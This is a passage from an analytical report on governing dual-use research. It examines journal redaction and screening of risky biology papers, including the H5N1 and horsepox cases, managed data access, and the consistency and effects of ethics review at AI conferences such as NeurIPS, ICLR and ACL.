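A discovery in California gives this argument some support. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They pointed out the danger themselves, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them withhold the genetic sequence, which its rules normally required authors to release. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, knew of no earlier redaction in the life sciences for security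 reasons. Later tests found that available antitoxins did work, so withholding the sequence had been less necessary than it seemed, but other scientists could still read about the discovery in the meantime.

Withholding one sequence at the authors' request is much easier than removing the central findings from two flu papers. Participants at the WHO meeting objected that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts, because the teams had not used novel methods. This is a good objection if the likely attacker is an expert. A novice might need the missing details, but would also struggle with the laboratory work. Redaction would therefore most hinder people who are skilled enough to repeat the experiments but not to devise them, and nobody knows how many such people want to cause harm.

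Someone would also have had to decide who could see the full papers. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was able and willing to do this, since one laboratory was in the Netherlands and the journals had readers all over the world. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, asked who would hold the data, what criteria they would use, and how a university or public health laboratory could keep the information confidential. In 2012 his journal decided that, as a general policy, it would neither redact key findings nor send them only to selected readers. A new institution could answer some of these objections to the arrangements available in 2012. In March of that year, the board itself had urged the US government to develop a way to give controlled access to sensitive results.

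Campbell also argued that redaction harms science. Other researchers cannot check a result if they cannot repeat the experiment, and young scientists may avoid a field in which they might not be able to publish. Controlled access would let approved laboratories attempt a replication, but fewer people would be looking for errors.

Secrecy could also have weakened defences against flu. Under a 2011 agreement, countries share virus samples and expect to benefit from the research. Indonesia and other countries had complained of receiving too little in return. Withholding the findings from countries that share samples might have discouraged them from sending the ones that would reveal a new pandemic strain.

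Even the virus's death rate was in dispute. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases of H5N1, 340 of them fatal. The virologist Peter Palese thought that a death rate based on these figures was too high because doctors mostly tested people sick enough to reach a hospital, but others defended it. The rate mattered because the board was weighing harm against benefit, though even a virus that kills one in a hundred of the people it infects could cause a terrible pandemic.

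Imperiale thought the spread of scientific expertise around the world gave the United States reason to guard its results more carefully. Other participants at the same National Academies meetings replied that foreign scientists could now produce and publish similar findings anyway, and that governments would do better to prepare for the dangers. The retired judge Ehrlich (2014) reported in *H5N1*, an account of the affair, that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

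### How often journals object

The bird-flu papers were a rare case. In 2003, a group of 32 journal editors agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits to society. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collected publishers' figures and showed that editors have rarely found such a paper. The table adds a later count that Campbell gave the National Academies.

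| Publisher or journal | Period | Submissions | Flagged or sent for security review | Rejected on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology (ASM) | after the 2003 statement | 16,000 (a sample) | 3 | 0 |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology | 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| *Nature* | 2015 to 2016 | not given | 6 | 0 |

The ASM journals sent about one manuscript in 5,300 for extra review, and Nature's publisher flagged about one in 2,600. NSABB reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, and journals published all six.

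ASM's screening is fairly thorough. Software searches each manuscript for worrying keywords and listed pathogens, and people check it against a set of questions. The editor-in-chief reads anything flagged and may consult a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. Yet *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) reports that by February 2023 ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with editorials.

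*One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey that David Resnik and colleagues sent to a random sample of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 responded. Only 12 of those (7.7 per cent) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 per cent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" but had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use. Another seemed to think that a "dual-use policy" meant using two methods of peer review.

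A smaller survey of 28 major journals in 2009 found formal policies at few English-language publishers and at none of the Russian and Chinese ones. In a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, about three-quarters agreed that editors should consider security risks, but only 11 had experience of a security review, and none had ever refused a paper on those grounds. These surveys are old, and journals may have adopted policies since.

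Dangerous manuscripts may be rare, but Rappert finds the low counts remarkable because US spending on biodefence research rose by billions of dollars after 2001, much of it for the kind of work most likely to raise concern. Imperiale told the National Academies that neither editors nor reviewers have the training to identify dual-use research. Some procedures also rely on authors to report problems in their own work. *Science Editor* notes that *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* have asked authors to do this, although an author who wants a prestigious publication has little reason to report one.

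The counts also leave out changes to papers. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have persuaded authors to redact or modify details several times, but nobody collects such cases across journals. Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023), in *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, found that organisations seldom write down how they manage biological risks and are reluctant to share their practices publicly.

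### The horsepox paper

Even a count of zero rejections on security grounds can be misleading, because security may be one of several reasons for turning a paper down. In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. The American company Tonix paid for the project, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. *Science* declined the paper. According to the magazine's news section, an editor told the team that the paper offered too little new biology to justify the administrative burden of handling dual-use research. A publisher could record that decision as an ordinary rejection rather than a security one.

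The earlier reviews had not stopped the project. Evans's laboratory had told Canadian regulators about its plans and sought their approval. Evans described the work to WHO's advisory committee on smallpox research in November 2016, and the committee wrote in its report that the authorities might not have fully appreciated the work's significance. The danger was that someone who wanted to recreate smallpox could learn from the project.

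*PLOS ONE* then sent the paper to its dual-use committee, which concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. The journal published it in January 2018. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists horsepox, the 1918 virus and the bird-flu papers as cases in which editors and advisers ultimately favoured publication.

Evans and his supporters argued that poxvirus synthesis was already foreseeable, since another team had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA by 2002. They said publication would alert governments that someone could remake smallpox. Critics replied that governments could have received that warning privately, and that smallpox vaccines already existed. They thought the paper made it easier for others to do similar work, and that the promised vaccine was too speculative to justify this.

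Both sides could accept that synthesising smallpox was theoretically possible, but they disagreed about how much one more worked example would help an attacker. The journal committee had little evidence on that question. It was also considering the paper more than a year after the WHO presentation, and after news reports that the experiment had succeeded, so rejection could have withheld only the details.

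### Preprints

Preprint servers post papers before peer review. If researchers post a manuscript on the day they submit it, as they often do with AI conference papers, the server's own check before posting matters most. Boston University's 2022 coronavirus study reached the public as a preprint.

*Preprinting Microbiology* (Schloss, 2017) urged preprint servers to adopt open policies on dual-use research and noted that traditional microbiology journals already had screening procedures. Publishers and editors were still comparing methods in September 2025, when WHO convened a meeting that included a preprint publisher (WHO, *Governance of dual-use research*).

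*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much sensitive material passes through the preprint server bioRxiv. The researchers collected 52,713 preprints posted there in 2024 and 2025, and a keyword search picked out 2,361 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It gave 114 papers an average of at least 3 on one or more of the nine dual-use criteria.

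If the same share of all the keyword matches qualified, the total would be about 270 papers, or one preprint in 200. Nature's publisher had flagged one submission in 2,600, but the comparison is weak because a high score meant that an abstract contained relevant technical content, and specialists did not check the results on a large scale. The scores also depended heavily on the model. Across all 17 criteria, GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-matched papers an average of 1.16, while a second OpenAI model gave them 0.19. A server's choice of model would therefore greatly affect which papers it sent to its staff.

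Still, automated screening could be useful as a first step. In the same study, 500 randomly chosen biology preprints without the keywords scored close to zero, so the method can at least quickly set aside plainly irrelevant papers. It would miss a dangerous paper that used unfamiliar terms or kept the sensitive part out of the abstract. A person would also have to read the flagged papers before the server posted them, which would slow a service that scientists value for its speed.

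### Managed access

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper whose most sensitive data are not public, though other researchers can apply to see them. In a Microsoft-led project, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues had tested the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. They found that AI protein-design tools could alter the sequences of harmful proteins enough for some of the software to miss them. The team told the software's makers, who improved their products before the paper came out, though some gaps remained.

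The full data would help a company test its screening, but they could also help someone evade it. The authors therefore gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Anyone can read the paper, but researchers must apply to IBBIS for the restricted material.

Applicants say who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material, and biosecurity experts review the request. The data and code are grouped into tiers by hazard, so applicants who need only the less sensitive files need not receive the rest. Successful applicants sign an agreement on use and confidentiality before they receive anything. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger passes, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

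This arrangement answers several of Campbell's questions from the bird-flu dispute, because one named body holds the data and decides who sees them. His question about confidentiality is harder to answer, because a signed agreement will restrain an honest researcher more than a dishonest one, and a single leak could make the restrictions useless. Reviewers may also trust an applicant from a famous university more readily than an equally legitimate one from a small laboratory in a poor country. Publishing the number of requests approved and refused, with reasons, would help outsiders judge whether the reviewers are too lax or too strict.

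The screening study was also an easier case than the bird-flu papers because its authors wanted the restrictions and readers could understand the main lesson without the files. In the flu papers, the mutations were a large part of the finding. For other risky work, Sharma and colleagues likewise recommend open summaries and controlled access to high-risk methods. With preprints, somebody would have to recognise the risk and separate the sensitive material before the server posted the paper.

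## Conference ethics review: what is flagged and what changes

Nature's publisher flagged about one biology manuscript in 2,600 as a security risk, while NeurIPS reviewers flagged one submission in 34 for ethics review in 2021. The NeurIPS rate is higher partly because reviewers could flag a paper for missing consent, a badly documented dataset or plagiarism, as well as for downstream harm. AI conferences have also published more about their flags, so outsiders can check how consistent the reviewers are and what authors do afterwards.

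### How NeurIPS handles a flagged paper

NeurIPS piloted its ethics review in 2020 with 22 ethics reviewers. They read only the flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. There were 13 such papers, according to the organisers' account in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity. In 2021 the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, regardless of its chances of acceptance.

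Bengio and colleagues, who ran the 2021 review, report that a technical reviewer could flag a paper by ticking a box on the review form and could choose from seven areas of concern, such as privacy or legal compliance. The paper's area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, could also flag it. An algorithm then looked for two ethics reviewers with the right expertise. In the end, 202 papers received two ethics reviews and 48 received one.

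The ethics reviewers worked while authors were already answering the technical reviewers, then joined the online discussion of the paper. The area chair considered both kinds of review before making a recommendation. Serious cases went to the conference's programme and ethics chairs, who could reject the paper or accept it on condition that the authors made certain changes.

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that anyone checked those changes before the conference accepted a paper only if acceptance was conditional. Otherwise, authors could promise a change in the discussion and then forget it.

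The procedure in 2026 is similar, but outsiders see little of it. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged submissions, and an ethics review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to release the review.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes three ways a conference can organise ethics review: ask the ordinary reviewers to do it, ask the area chairs, or recruit a separate committee. Ordinary reviewers may lack the knowledge or the time, and area chairs may have too many papers. A separate committee can include philosophers and privacy experts, but it depends on ordinary reviewers, who have the least training in ethics, to send it the right papers.

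### Flag rates and downstream concerns

| NeurIPS | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Main-track papers flagged for applications and impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 52 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.37% | 47 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.77% | 76 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.48% | not given |

The 2022 figures are uncertain. The table uses totals that NeurIPS (2023) published a year later, with 362 flagged papers in the main track and 112 in a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), written by the chairs who ran that review, gives 419 and 81. For 2023, the counts for each type of concern are safer to use than the percentages, which look wrong because the organisers seem to have divided that year's counts by the 2022 total.

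The 2024 figures come from NeurIPS (2024). For 2025, the fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) reports 21,575 submissions and 641 ethics reviewers, but not the number of flags.

Changes in how reviewers used the form could explain both the fall in the flag rate in 2023 and the rise to its highest level yet that followed. In 2022 a reviewer could flag a paper without naming any concern. The chairs had to read 115 such papers themselves, and 103 had no apparent ethical issue. In 2023 NeurIPS made main-track reviewers name at least one area of concern, which would discourage careless flags even if the research had not changed. The 2023 organisers took the lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but by the same reasoning the later rise would mean that researchers had become careless again.

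Other conferences have the same problem. ACL Rolling Review complained in 2024 that reviewers flagged a "huge majority" of papers with no justification, or with entries such as "None". Many other flags were for a missing ethics section, which is optional.

The category closest to downstream harm is "inappropriate potential applications and impact". In 2021, 52 papers were flagged in this category, more than in any other, or about one main-track submission in 175. In 2023, 76 main-track papers were flagged in it, or about one in 160.

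These counts probably understate the flags for downstream harm. A biased model usually hurts people only once somebody uses it, but a reviewer might flag it under discrimination instead. The privacy category covers both data collected without consent, which is a problem with the research process, and tools that others could use for surveillance. On the other hand, each count includes mistaken flags.

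In 2021 the form caused some confusion by listing plagiarism as an example of an ethical issue, and 47 papers were flagged under research integrity. NeurIPS now deals with plagiarism and fraud under a separate code of conduct, while its code of ethics covers both the research process and the effects on society.

The ethics reviewers' expertise did not match the concerns flagged very well. In 2021, 92 of the 105 reviewers had expertise in discrimination and bias, the concern raised about 34 papers. Only 47 had expertise in applications and impact. The review form's wording may also steer people towards some dangers more than others. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the 2026 review form for ICML, another large machine-learning conference, gives "human rights concerns" as its example of a harmful application. That example may make a reviewer think of face recognition,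 but probably not of a model that predicts how influenza escapes antibodies.

### Harms that are normal for the field

NeurIPS explicitly lets reviewers consider downstream harm, but other conferences have been less clear. In 2023 the programme chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) sorted 190 flagged papers to decide which needed its ethics committee. Under ICLR's published guidelines, a paper about a model with possible ethical biases stayed with the programme chairs if nobody had deployed the model and there was no immediate harm. Other difficult cases could go to the committee. Downstream harm has usually not happened when a paper is submitted, so a test of immediate harm will tend to keep papers that risk it from reaching the committee.

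The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, gives mixed instructions. Its *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* advises limiting ethics chairs to problems in the "execution of the research", but its list of problems for reviewers to look for includes failing to consider how applications might harm society.

ACL's example of a good ethics review concerns an imagined paper on a system that could reveal, rightly or wrongly, that someone is gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and writes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release the model, data or code. Stanford's human-subjects board had no mandate to ask for that when it approved the study of sexual orientation and dating photographs.

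ACL Rolling Review reserves full ethics review for papers that pose an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. A dataset about misinformation, for instance, does not need one merely because somebody could misuse it. The rule saves work, but if hundreds of papers each make voice cloning slightly better, reviewers may pass them all because none is unusual.

Some NeurIPS reviewers have reasoned the same way. Liu and colleagues read all 96 ethics reviews that were public for the 2021 conference, covering 50 papers. In 14 reviews, the reviewer described the problem as part of a larger one in the subfield or the field. One reviewer acknowledged that people could misuse a certain kind of image generator, but did not think this should prevent acceptance because the concern was not unique to that kind. Rejecting one paper while accepting a dozen like it would be hard to justify,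 but when reviewers consider each paper separately, nobody considers the dozen together.

### Two committees, the same papers

The best evidence on how consistently reviewers flag papers comes from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021. The organisers chose a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each paper two committees that did not know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* that 882 of these papers were still under review when authors received their first reviews. The first set of committees flagged 23 of them and the second flagged 22.

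| | Second set flagged | Second set did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First set did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The two sets agreed on 843 papers, or 95.6 per cent, most of which neither had flagged. If each had flagged as many papers as it did, but at random, they would have agreed on about 95.0 per cent.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11.

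The flags were not completely random. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), and an overlap of three or more only about one time in 50. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13 per cent of the time. The kappa figure is imprecise because it depends on so few papers. One more shared flag would have raised it to 0.16, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.07.

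The same committees were more consistent in deciding which papers to accept. They disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, for a kappa of about 0.34. Researchers already complain that acceptance at NeurIPS is a lottery, and ethics flags appear to depend even more on chance, though the comparison is rough because kappa tends to be low for rare events such as ethics flags.

The overlap also allows an estimate of how many papers both sets missed, by the method ecologists use to count fish. The second set flagged three of the first set's 23 papers, or 13 per cent. If it found the same share of all the papers that merited a flag, there were about 169 such papers (23 × 22 ÷ 3). The two sets together found 42, about a quarter. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 169 to 137.

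False positives raise this estimate. Two reviewers who flag papers by mistake will usually flag different ones, so their mistakes lengthen both lists while adding little to the overlap. If 35 per cent of the flags on each list were mistaken but all three shared flags were right, removing the mistakes would shorten the lists to about 15 and 14 papers and lower the estimated total to about 71.

Shared blind spots lower the estimate. If machine-learning specialists generally fail to see the danger in a model of viral sequences, for example, papers about such models will be missing from both lists and from the estimate. The figure of 169 also covers every kind of ethical concern. Bengio and colleagues do not say which concerns the 42 papers raised, so nobody can calculate a separate figure for downstream harm from the published numbers.

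In 2021, both ethics reviewers ticked a box saying there was no ethical issue for about 35 per cent of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews. Only one did for about 26 per cent, and neither did for the remaining 39 per cent. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for instance because the results were poorly presented.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.49 for the ethics reviewers, if leaving the box blank meant that the reviewer saw an issue. So the ethics reviewers agreed fairly often about the papers they were sent, while the technical reviewers rarely agreed about which papers to send. The two groups' figures are not strictly comparable, because about half of the ethics reviewers' verdicts were "no issue" while technical reviewers rarely flag papers. But they suggest that NeurIPS had more trouble deciding which papers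 to send for ethics review than recognizing issues in the papers sent.

The specialists agreed less about whether authors had dealt with a problem. In about 35 per cent of cases, one reviewer thought the authors had not acknowledged the issue and the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately. An author could therefore get opposite answers about whether a paper needed any change.

Only eight papers at the 2021 conference were flagged by more than one technical reviewer, so a paper's referral usually depended on one person noticing a concern and flagging it.

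The organisers also searched for papers that reviewers had missed. Late in the 2021 process, they looked for datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. Bengio and colleagues recommended making such searches systematic and running them earlier. In 2022 the chairs again used keywords such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" to find papers with clear problems that reviewers had overlooked. Neither team reported how many it found.

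A keyword search does not depend on a reviewer's attention, but somebody has to think of the danger first, so it works very well for a withdrawn dataset, which has a name, and less well for misuse that nobody has imagined. Conferences could at least copy the microbiology journals, whose software searches for listed pathogens. A search for "influenza" would have flagged the virologist's AI paper, whatever its reviewers thought.

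### What the conferences required

| Conference | Papers flagged | Ethics reviews | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | not given | 13 papers | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 | 250 papers | 8 | 1 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | at least 20 in detail | 5 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 75 judged to need one | not given | 4 recommended |

Conferences seldom reject a paper for ethical reasons. NeurIPS appears to have been strictest in its pilot year, when it rejected four of the 13 papers that received ethics reviews. The organisers wrote that they had rejected the four "because of ethical considerations", but Liu and colleagues report that in 2020 a paper could not be rejected on ethical grounds alone, so the four may have had other weaknesses too.

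In 2021 the main track rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight, all of which eventually got in. These nine made up 3.4 per cent of flagged papers. The chairs rejected the one paper because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. With more time, it might also have been conditionally accepted.

Flagged papers fared worse overall. NeurIPS accepted 16 per cent of them, compared with 25.6 per cent of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent overall. The flags may have made some difference, but reviewers also flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, and those papers would have done badly anyway.

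The dataset track produced more serious findings. In 2022 the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 of the 81 papers flagged there. They rated two as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The concerns included consent, anonymity and data scraped from the web. Other people will reuse a dataset, so fixing its documentation or removing names from it can directly reduce later harm.

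At ACL's 2024 conference, the chairs decided that 75 of the 391 flagged papers needed a full ethics review. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists 56 verdicts: one paper with no issue, 24 with minor issues, 27 with major issues and four that the committee recommended rejecting. Withdrawals and early rejections probably account for most of the difference between 75 and 56.

Authors who submit through ACL Rolling Review receive their reviews before deciding whether to "commit" the paper to a particular conference. Only one of the four papers recommended for rejection was committed to ACL, which rejected it. The other three could be revised, abandoned or submitted elsewhere.

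| Ethics verdict | Papers | Committed to ACL | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor issues | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Major issues | 26 (27 in another count) | 7 | 3 |
| Recommended for rejection | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Authors committed most of the papers with minor issues to ACL, but only about a quarter of those with major issues. A harsh ethics review may have discouraged the rest, or their papers may also have had poor technical reviews. Either way, the committee lost control over most of the papers with major issues before ACL made a decision. The conference accepted three papers with major issues after considering the authors' responses and the advice of senior area chairs.

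Attacks on language models were one of the main themes that year. The ethics committee advised researchers who find a weakness in a product to tell the company before publishing and give it a chance to fix the problem. This would reduce the harm from a paper without removing any of its content, but only if the researchers hear the advice in time.

Of the 96 NeurIPS ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read, 64 recommended adding something to the paper, such as a discussion of misuse or more documentation. Only six recommended removing something. In 49 reviews, reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem. In 26, they suggested ways to reduce the harm, though some of these suggestions only asked for a fuller discussion of possible safeguards.

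Some reviewers asked for changes to the research itself. After one ethics reviewer objected to the use of a withdrawn collection of 80 million small images, the authors agreed to replace it. They said they had used it because an earlier conference paper had. A reviewer of another paper, which described a privacy attack, wrote that ideally the authors would present a defence alongside it, but that a discussion of possible protections would be acceptable.

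Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public ethics reviews, and each time were open to at least some of the suggestions. The public reviews come mostly from accepted papers and leave out 215 rejected ones, so these authors are not typical. Across the whole conference, authors replied to only 31 per cent of ethics reviews. It is also easy to promise changes while reviewers are still deciding, so what authors do after the final decision is a harder test of their openness.

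### What authors do after a rejection

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed flagged papers after ICLR rejected them or their authors withdrew them. The study used ICLR because the conference publishes every submission and its reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree.

The researchers collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, and found 2,498 papers that a reviewer had flagged. The public data contained no flags for 2021, but the number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were either rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors.

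Because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or author list before submitting it elsewhere, the team searched a large index of scholarly papers using title variants, surnames and key terms. The search produced 6,618 candidates. The team kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers and confirmed 446 resubmissions. For each one, it found the original concern in the review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

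| What changed after the flag | Resubmissions |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Procedures and methods | 57 |
| Mainly procedures | 14 |
| Mainly methods | 5 |

In 370 of the 446 cases, or 83 per cent, the authors left the flagged methods and procedures as they were. Some rewrote their claims or added a discussion of harms, but did not change the data, models or release plans in the way the reviewer wanted. In the other 76 cases, the authors made more substantial changes, such as adding safety tests, obtaining consent or ethics approval, removing identifying details, or changing who could get the data.

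The team then read the full review histories of 25 papers, four of which raised concerns about harmful applications. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and some of those concessions were missing from the next version. Usually only one of three to five reviewers mentioned ethics. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others did, so the authors had more to gain by answering the technical complaints.

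The researchers sent interview invitations for all 25 papers, and three authors accepted. The first said that the resubmission was "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics. The second had cut one part of the paper and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, but still saw peer review as "an editorial process" that affected how to tell the story. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip.

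Two committees seldom flag the same paper, so if someone resubmits a flagged paper without changing it, there is a good chance that the next reviewers will not raise the concern.

The 83 per cent figure may overstate how often authors ignored real dangers, because Nishi and colleagues started from reviewers' flags, and many flags are mistaken. If 35 per cent of these were false positives, as the NeurIPS ethics reviewers' verdicts suggest, and none of those led to changes, then authors changed the research in about 26 per cent of the cases that deserved it, compared with 17 per cent of all flagged cases.

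The study also omits some possible successes. The researchers traced only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. If an author dropped a dangerous project because of a flag, there was no resubmission to find. The researchers also did not follow papers ICLR accepted, although a conference has the most power over authors when it can make acceptance conditional.

Other limitations could make review look more effective than it is. The 76 papers with real changes may have changed for reasons unrelated to the ethics flag, since authors often run new experiments between submissions. The team had no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often that happens. It also did not report separate results for downstream harm, so the 17 per cent may consist largely of fixes to consent and data handling, which are easier to make. The three interviews illustrate how some authors think, but they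 are too few to show how common those views are.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit to a new conference. An independent ethics reviewer could then check whether the concern still applied, without telling the new technical reviewers about the earlier verdict. This would make it harder to avoid a concern by resubmitting elsewhere, though an author who had been flagged by mistake would have to answer the same objection twice. It would not affect a model that was already online.

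They also propose matching reviewers to papers more carefully and reviewing ethics before researchers collect their data. Early review would address the timing problem, as Stanford's panel does by reviewing proposals before it releases a grant. But conference organizers do not know who will submit a paper next year. The researchers suggest requiring an early ethics submission from anyone who wants to submit a full paper, which would be a big change for a field where people often finish papers just before the deadline.

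### Review as education

The organisers of these reviews would object to being judged by how many papers they reject. Bengio and colleagues described the 2021 process as "educational, not prohibitive" and wrote that they did not want to police submissions. They therefore sent even papers with no chance of acceptance to ethics reviewers, so that the authors could use the advice in a later version. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) likewise makes feedback to authors the main goal and reserves rejection for gross violations. When NeurIPS has rejected papers on ethical grounds, it has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

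Conferences have good reasons to be cautious about rejecting papers. Ethical standards and laws differ between countries, and Luccioni and colleagues noted that access to human-subjects boards also varies greatly. According to the *Computational Complexity* post, a paper might deserve rejection for professional misconduct or biased data, but reviewers should not turn papers down because they dislike the results or the questions. If flags were as inconsistent as they were in 2021, a stricter conference would also punish some authors and spare others who had done the same thing.

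Teaching researchers to think about misuse could have a wider effect than rejecting their papers, because it may change how they design later projects, while a rejected paper can soon appear elsewhere. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as one reason for their own internal reviews. Some of those reviews take place early enough to change a project.

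An educational process still needs to show that people learn from it. If authors had absorbed the advice, we would expect to see it first in the next version of the same paper, but most of the papers that Nishi and colleagues traced had not changed in substance. Authors may take longer to absorb the advice, or may apply it only in new projects, which Nishi and colleagues did not examine.

Keeping ethics reviews private also limits how many people can learn from them. The chairs of the 2022 review saw a clear educational benefit in publishing the reviews, but worried about unhelpful public attention. NeurIPS has left the choice to authors, who have little reason to publicise ethical concerns about their own work. The internet researchers interviewed for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* got more practical guidance from the ethics sections of published papers than from formal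 guidelines, even though they found some of the sections performative. This suggests that researchers lose useful guidance when ethics reviews stay private. A conference could publish its reviews with the names removed, or collect a few instructive cases each year, although specialists might still recognise the papers.

The flags' inconsistency would make it easier to test whether the education works. If luck largely decides which of two similar papers a reviewer flags, researchers can compare what the two groups of authors do next. For example, they could take all the face recognition papers submitted in one year and check whether authors whose papers were flagged later released their models more cautiously than the other authors. They would have to allow for reviewers' tendency to flag weaker papers, but they would not need to wait for anyone to misuse a model. They would also learn whether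 a flag affects authors' later projects as well as the wording of the flagged paper.

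## Whether later harms can be foreseen at the time of review

When someone misuses published research, it may be that nobody could have foreseen the misuse, or that a competent reviewer could have foreseen it but none did. Someone may also have foreseen it but kept quiet or failed to persuade anyone to act. These cases look alike from the outside, because in each one a board approved a project and harm followed.

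The best way to prevent a similar harm depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the first one, and whether anyone did. If nobody could have foreseen it, better reviewers would not have helped, and the best protection is to watch how people use the results and respond quickly. If reviewers overlooked a foreseeable harm, they may need more time or different expertise. If people ignored a warning, more foresight would not have helped, and the person who gave the warning needed more power. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who makes a similar distinction when assigning blame. She calls it negligence to fail to foresee and reduce an unreasonable risk, and recklessness to go ahead in spite of one.

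Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) point out in *That's important, but* that an "unintended" consequence may be one that the researcher fully expected, so calling a harm unintended doesn't show that it was unforeseen. The best evidence that someone foresaw a harm is a warning written before it happened. Without one, investigators have to guess what a reasonable person would have noticed at the time.

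### Collingridge's dilemma

The scholar David Collingridge argued that some harms escape control however careful people are. Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*). By the time people can see the technology's effects on society, changing it has become slow, difficult and expensive.

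Collingridge was writing about social consequences in general, which depend on choices that many people have yet to make. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of software that classifies the emotional tone of a text. Developers first built it to assess product reviews, and others later used it to predict suicidal intent. A reviewer reading the original papers would have had little reason to expect that use.

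Specific misuse is often easier to predict because it follows from what the research does. A model that predicts which influenza variants escape antibodies could help someone choose such a variant. A program that swaps faces could put a real person into a fake video. Reviewers can see either danger without predicting how society will change. They will find it much harder to predict who will misuse the work, when, on what scale, and whether that person will use this project or a similar one. So for deliberate misuse, the dilemma's first problem, that harms are hard to predict early, applies mainly to timing and scale.

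How well harms can be dealt with after publication depends on how researchers release their work. A company that keeps a model on its own servers, instead of letting people download it, can ban users or change the model years later, although a banned user can try another company's model.

### What AI researchers predicted in 2020

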